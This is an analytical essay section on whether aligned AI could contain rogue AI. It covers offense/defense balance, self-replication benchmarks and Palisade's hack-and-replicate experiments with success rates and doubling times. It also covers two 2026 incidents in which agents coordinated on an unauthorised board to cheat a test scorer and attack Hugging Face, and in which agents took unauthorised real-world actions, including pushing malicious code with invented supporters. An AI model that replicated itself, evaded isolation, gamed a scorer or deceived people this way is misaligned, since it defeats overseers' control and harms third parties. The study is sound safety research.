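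A commenter objected that aligned AIs would have to be able to counter every dangerous technology a rogue AI might develop, which is a lot to prove. This objection is weaker for cyber conflict than for biological weapons, because backups and disconnection limit the damage from many cyberattacks. PauseAI's *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety* points out that a virus copies itself, while people have to produce and distribute a vaccine. The comparison only partly applies to software, because a patch can be copied quickly even though installing it is slow.

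According to *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?*, a defensive AI can succeed only if developers first learn to align it reliably, which they can't yet do. It must also keep a strong strategic advantage over any unaligned AI. That advantage depends partly on the "alignment tax", the performance an AI loses because its developers make it safe. Suppose the tax is 20%, so a rogue copy without the safety measures is 1.25 times as effective as an aligned one. If the defensive AI has a nine-to-one majority, this difference hardly matters under Lanchester's laws, but it is enough for the rogue AI to win under random contact.

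Coordination among defensive AIs would solve the problem of owners who fight separately, but a coordinated group strong enough to stop every rogue AI might become too powerful for anyone to challenge.

More machines may also not make up for missing abilities. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* proposes that aligned AIs can hold off misaligned ones indefinitely only if they have broadly all the same capabilities, though perhaps at different levels. The author calls this more or less right and supports it with analogies, not a proof. The thesis fits the search for flaws fairly well, because extra compute doesn't remove a model's blind spots. It fits less well where defenders can use something the attacker lacks, such as a power switch.

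*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* considers several areas of conflict and favours a "Swiss cheese" defence, in which each layer has holes but an attacker has to get through every layer. It also concludes that the balance between attack and defence is uncertain, and that rogue AI could therefore remain an existential threat even if developers solved alignment. If that is right, a compute majority is a useful layer of defence but does not guarantee safety.

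### Tests of self-replication

A rogue AI might start with hardly any compute, in which case its growth rate would matter more than its share. METR described this danger in 2024 in its "rogue replication threat model". *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as a distinct class of threat from autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. According to the paper, Anthropic and OpenAI have since given replication less weight in their safety policies. In OpenAI's policy, for example, replication no longer determines whether the company can release a model.

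AISI's *RepliBench* tests the abilities an AI would need to replicate itself. Its 86 tasks, in 20 groups, cover obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights, setting up copies on new computers and keeping them running. On 11 of these groups, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

The models were better at obtaining money and compute than at setting up copies and keeping them running, which are the skills a lasting population needs most. The tasks are also simplified. AISI says a model that fails some of them probably can't replicate on its own, but passing all of them wouldn't guarantee that it can. In its trends report, AISI judged the models of 2025 unlikely to succeed in real conditions and said it had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate without being asked.

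Air and colleagues, at Palisade Research, tested the whole process. They asked AI agents to break into a computer with one easy flaw and set up a working copy of a model there. Claude and GPT agents can't copy their own weights, which their companies keep private, so they copied an open model, Qwen3.5-122B, instead. The results leave out runs in which the model refused:

| Model | Released | Model copied | Working copy |
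|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | – | Itself | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | – | Itself | 33% |

The copies could sometimes repeat the process. When copies of Qwen3.5-122B attacked another computer, 9% of the runs produced a working copy, and 6% did so at the next step. At these rates, to replace itself, a copy would have to make about 11 to 17 attempts on average before somebody removed it. In a separate trial, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three others, in different countries, in two hours and 41 minutes.

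The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a simulator that Palisade built from these results. In the simulation, which assumes an unlimited supply of targets as easy as those in the experiment, Opus produces 13,000 copies in 12 hours, a doubling time of about 53 minutes. The simulation also seems to assume that every copy is as capable as Opus, although the copies in the experiment were Qwen models with much lower success rates. Palisade calls the result an upper limit.

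To stop growth at that rate, defenders would have to remove each copy within about 76 minutes on average. Intrusions usually last much longer. Mandiant reported a median time to detection of 14 days for 2025. If copies survived that long on average, the population would shrink only if they replicated at less than about 1/265 of the rate in the simulation.

It might well grow that slowly. Palisade told the agents which machine to attack, and the machines had the chips to run the model and no real defences. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside a laboratory would be finding vulnerable servers with suitable chips. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and said that even a medium level of monitoring might make the results look far less frightening. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, thinks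 the world is rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. The experiment doesn't settle their disagreement, because nobody in it was trying to detect or remove the copies.

### Two incidents in July 2026

The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together even though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) gives a higher count of "thousands" of agents on the board.

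Only a minority of the agents used the board, but most of those active on it on 11 July joined the attack. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, and the group did things that no agent could have done alone. This supports the idea in Crawley and Tanaka's model that larger groups of AI agents can do more than smaller ones. It also weakens the assumption that thousands of copies on a defender's machines would behave independently.

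But the agents were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it, not to build a lasting population. They ran on OpenAI's computing infrastructure, and activity dropped after many of their runs ended on 12 July. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Their data also left out a small part of the activity.

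On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of them described the attack as a major warning shot that might be the last. This seems fair as a warning about cooperation and control, but the attack is weaker evidence about whether rogue agents could obtain their own compute and keep it.

AISI had its own incident later that month, described in its *Incident Report* (2026), which covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven AI models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to argue for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

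The percentages don't apply to normal use, because AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear solvable only by going outside its limits. The agents didn't break out of their isolated test environment or attack AISI's own systems.

AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of the first alert on 28 July, fast enough to contain even the growth in Palisade's simulation. But the unauthorised actions had begun on 25 July. At that simulation's growth rate, three days is enough for about 80 doublings, so a population of copies with easy targets would have run out of them long before anyone noticed. For a quick response to contain such growth, monitoring would have to detect the first copies.

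Some of the agents' work outlasted their own runs. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Information and accounts take almost no compute to keep, but a lasting rogue population would also need machines to run on. Neither incident shows that the agents could keep machines from owners who tried to take them back.
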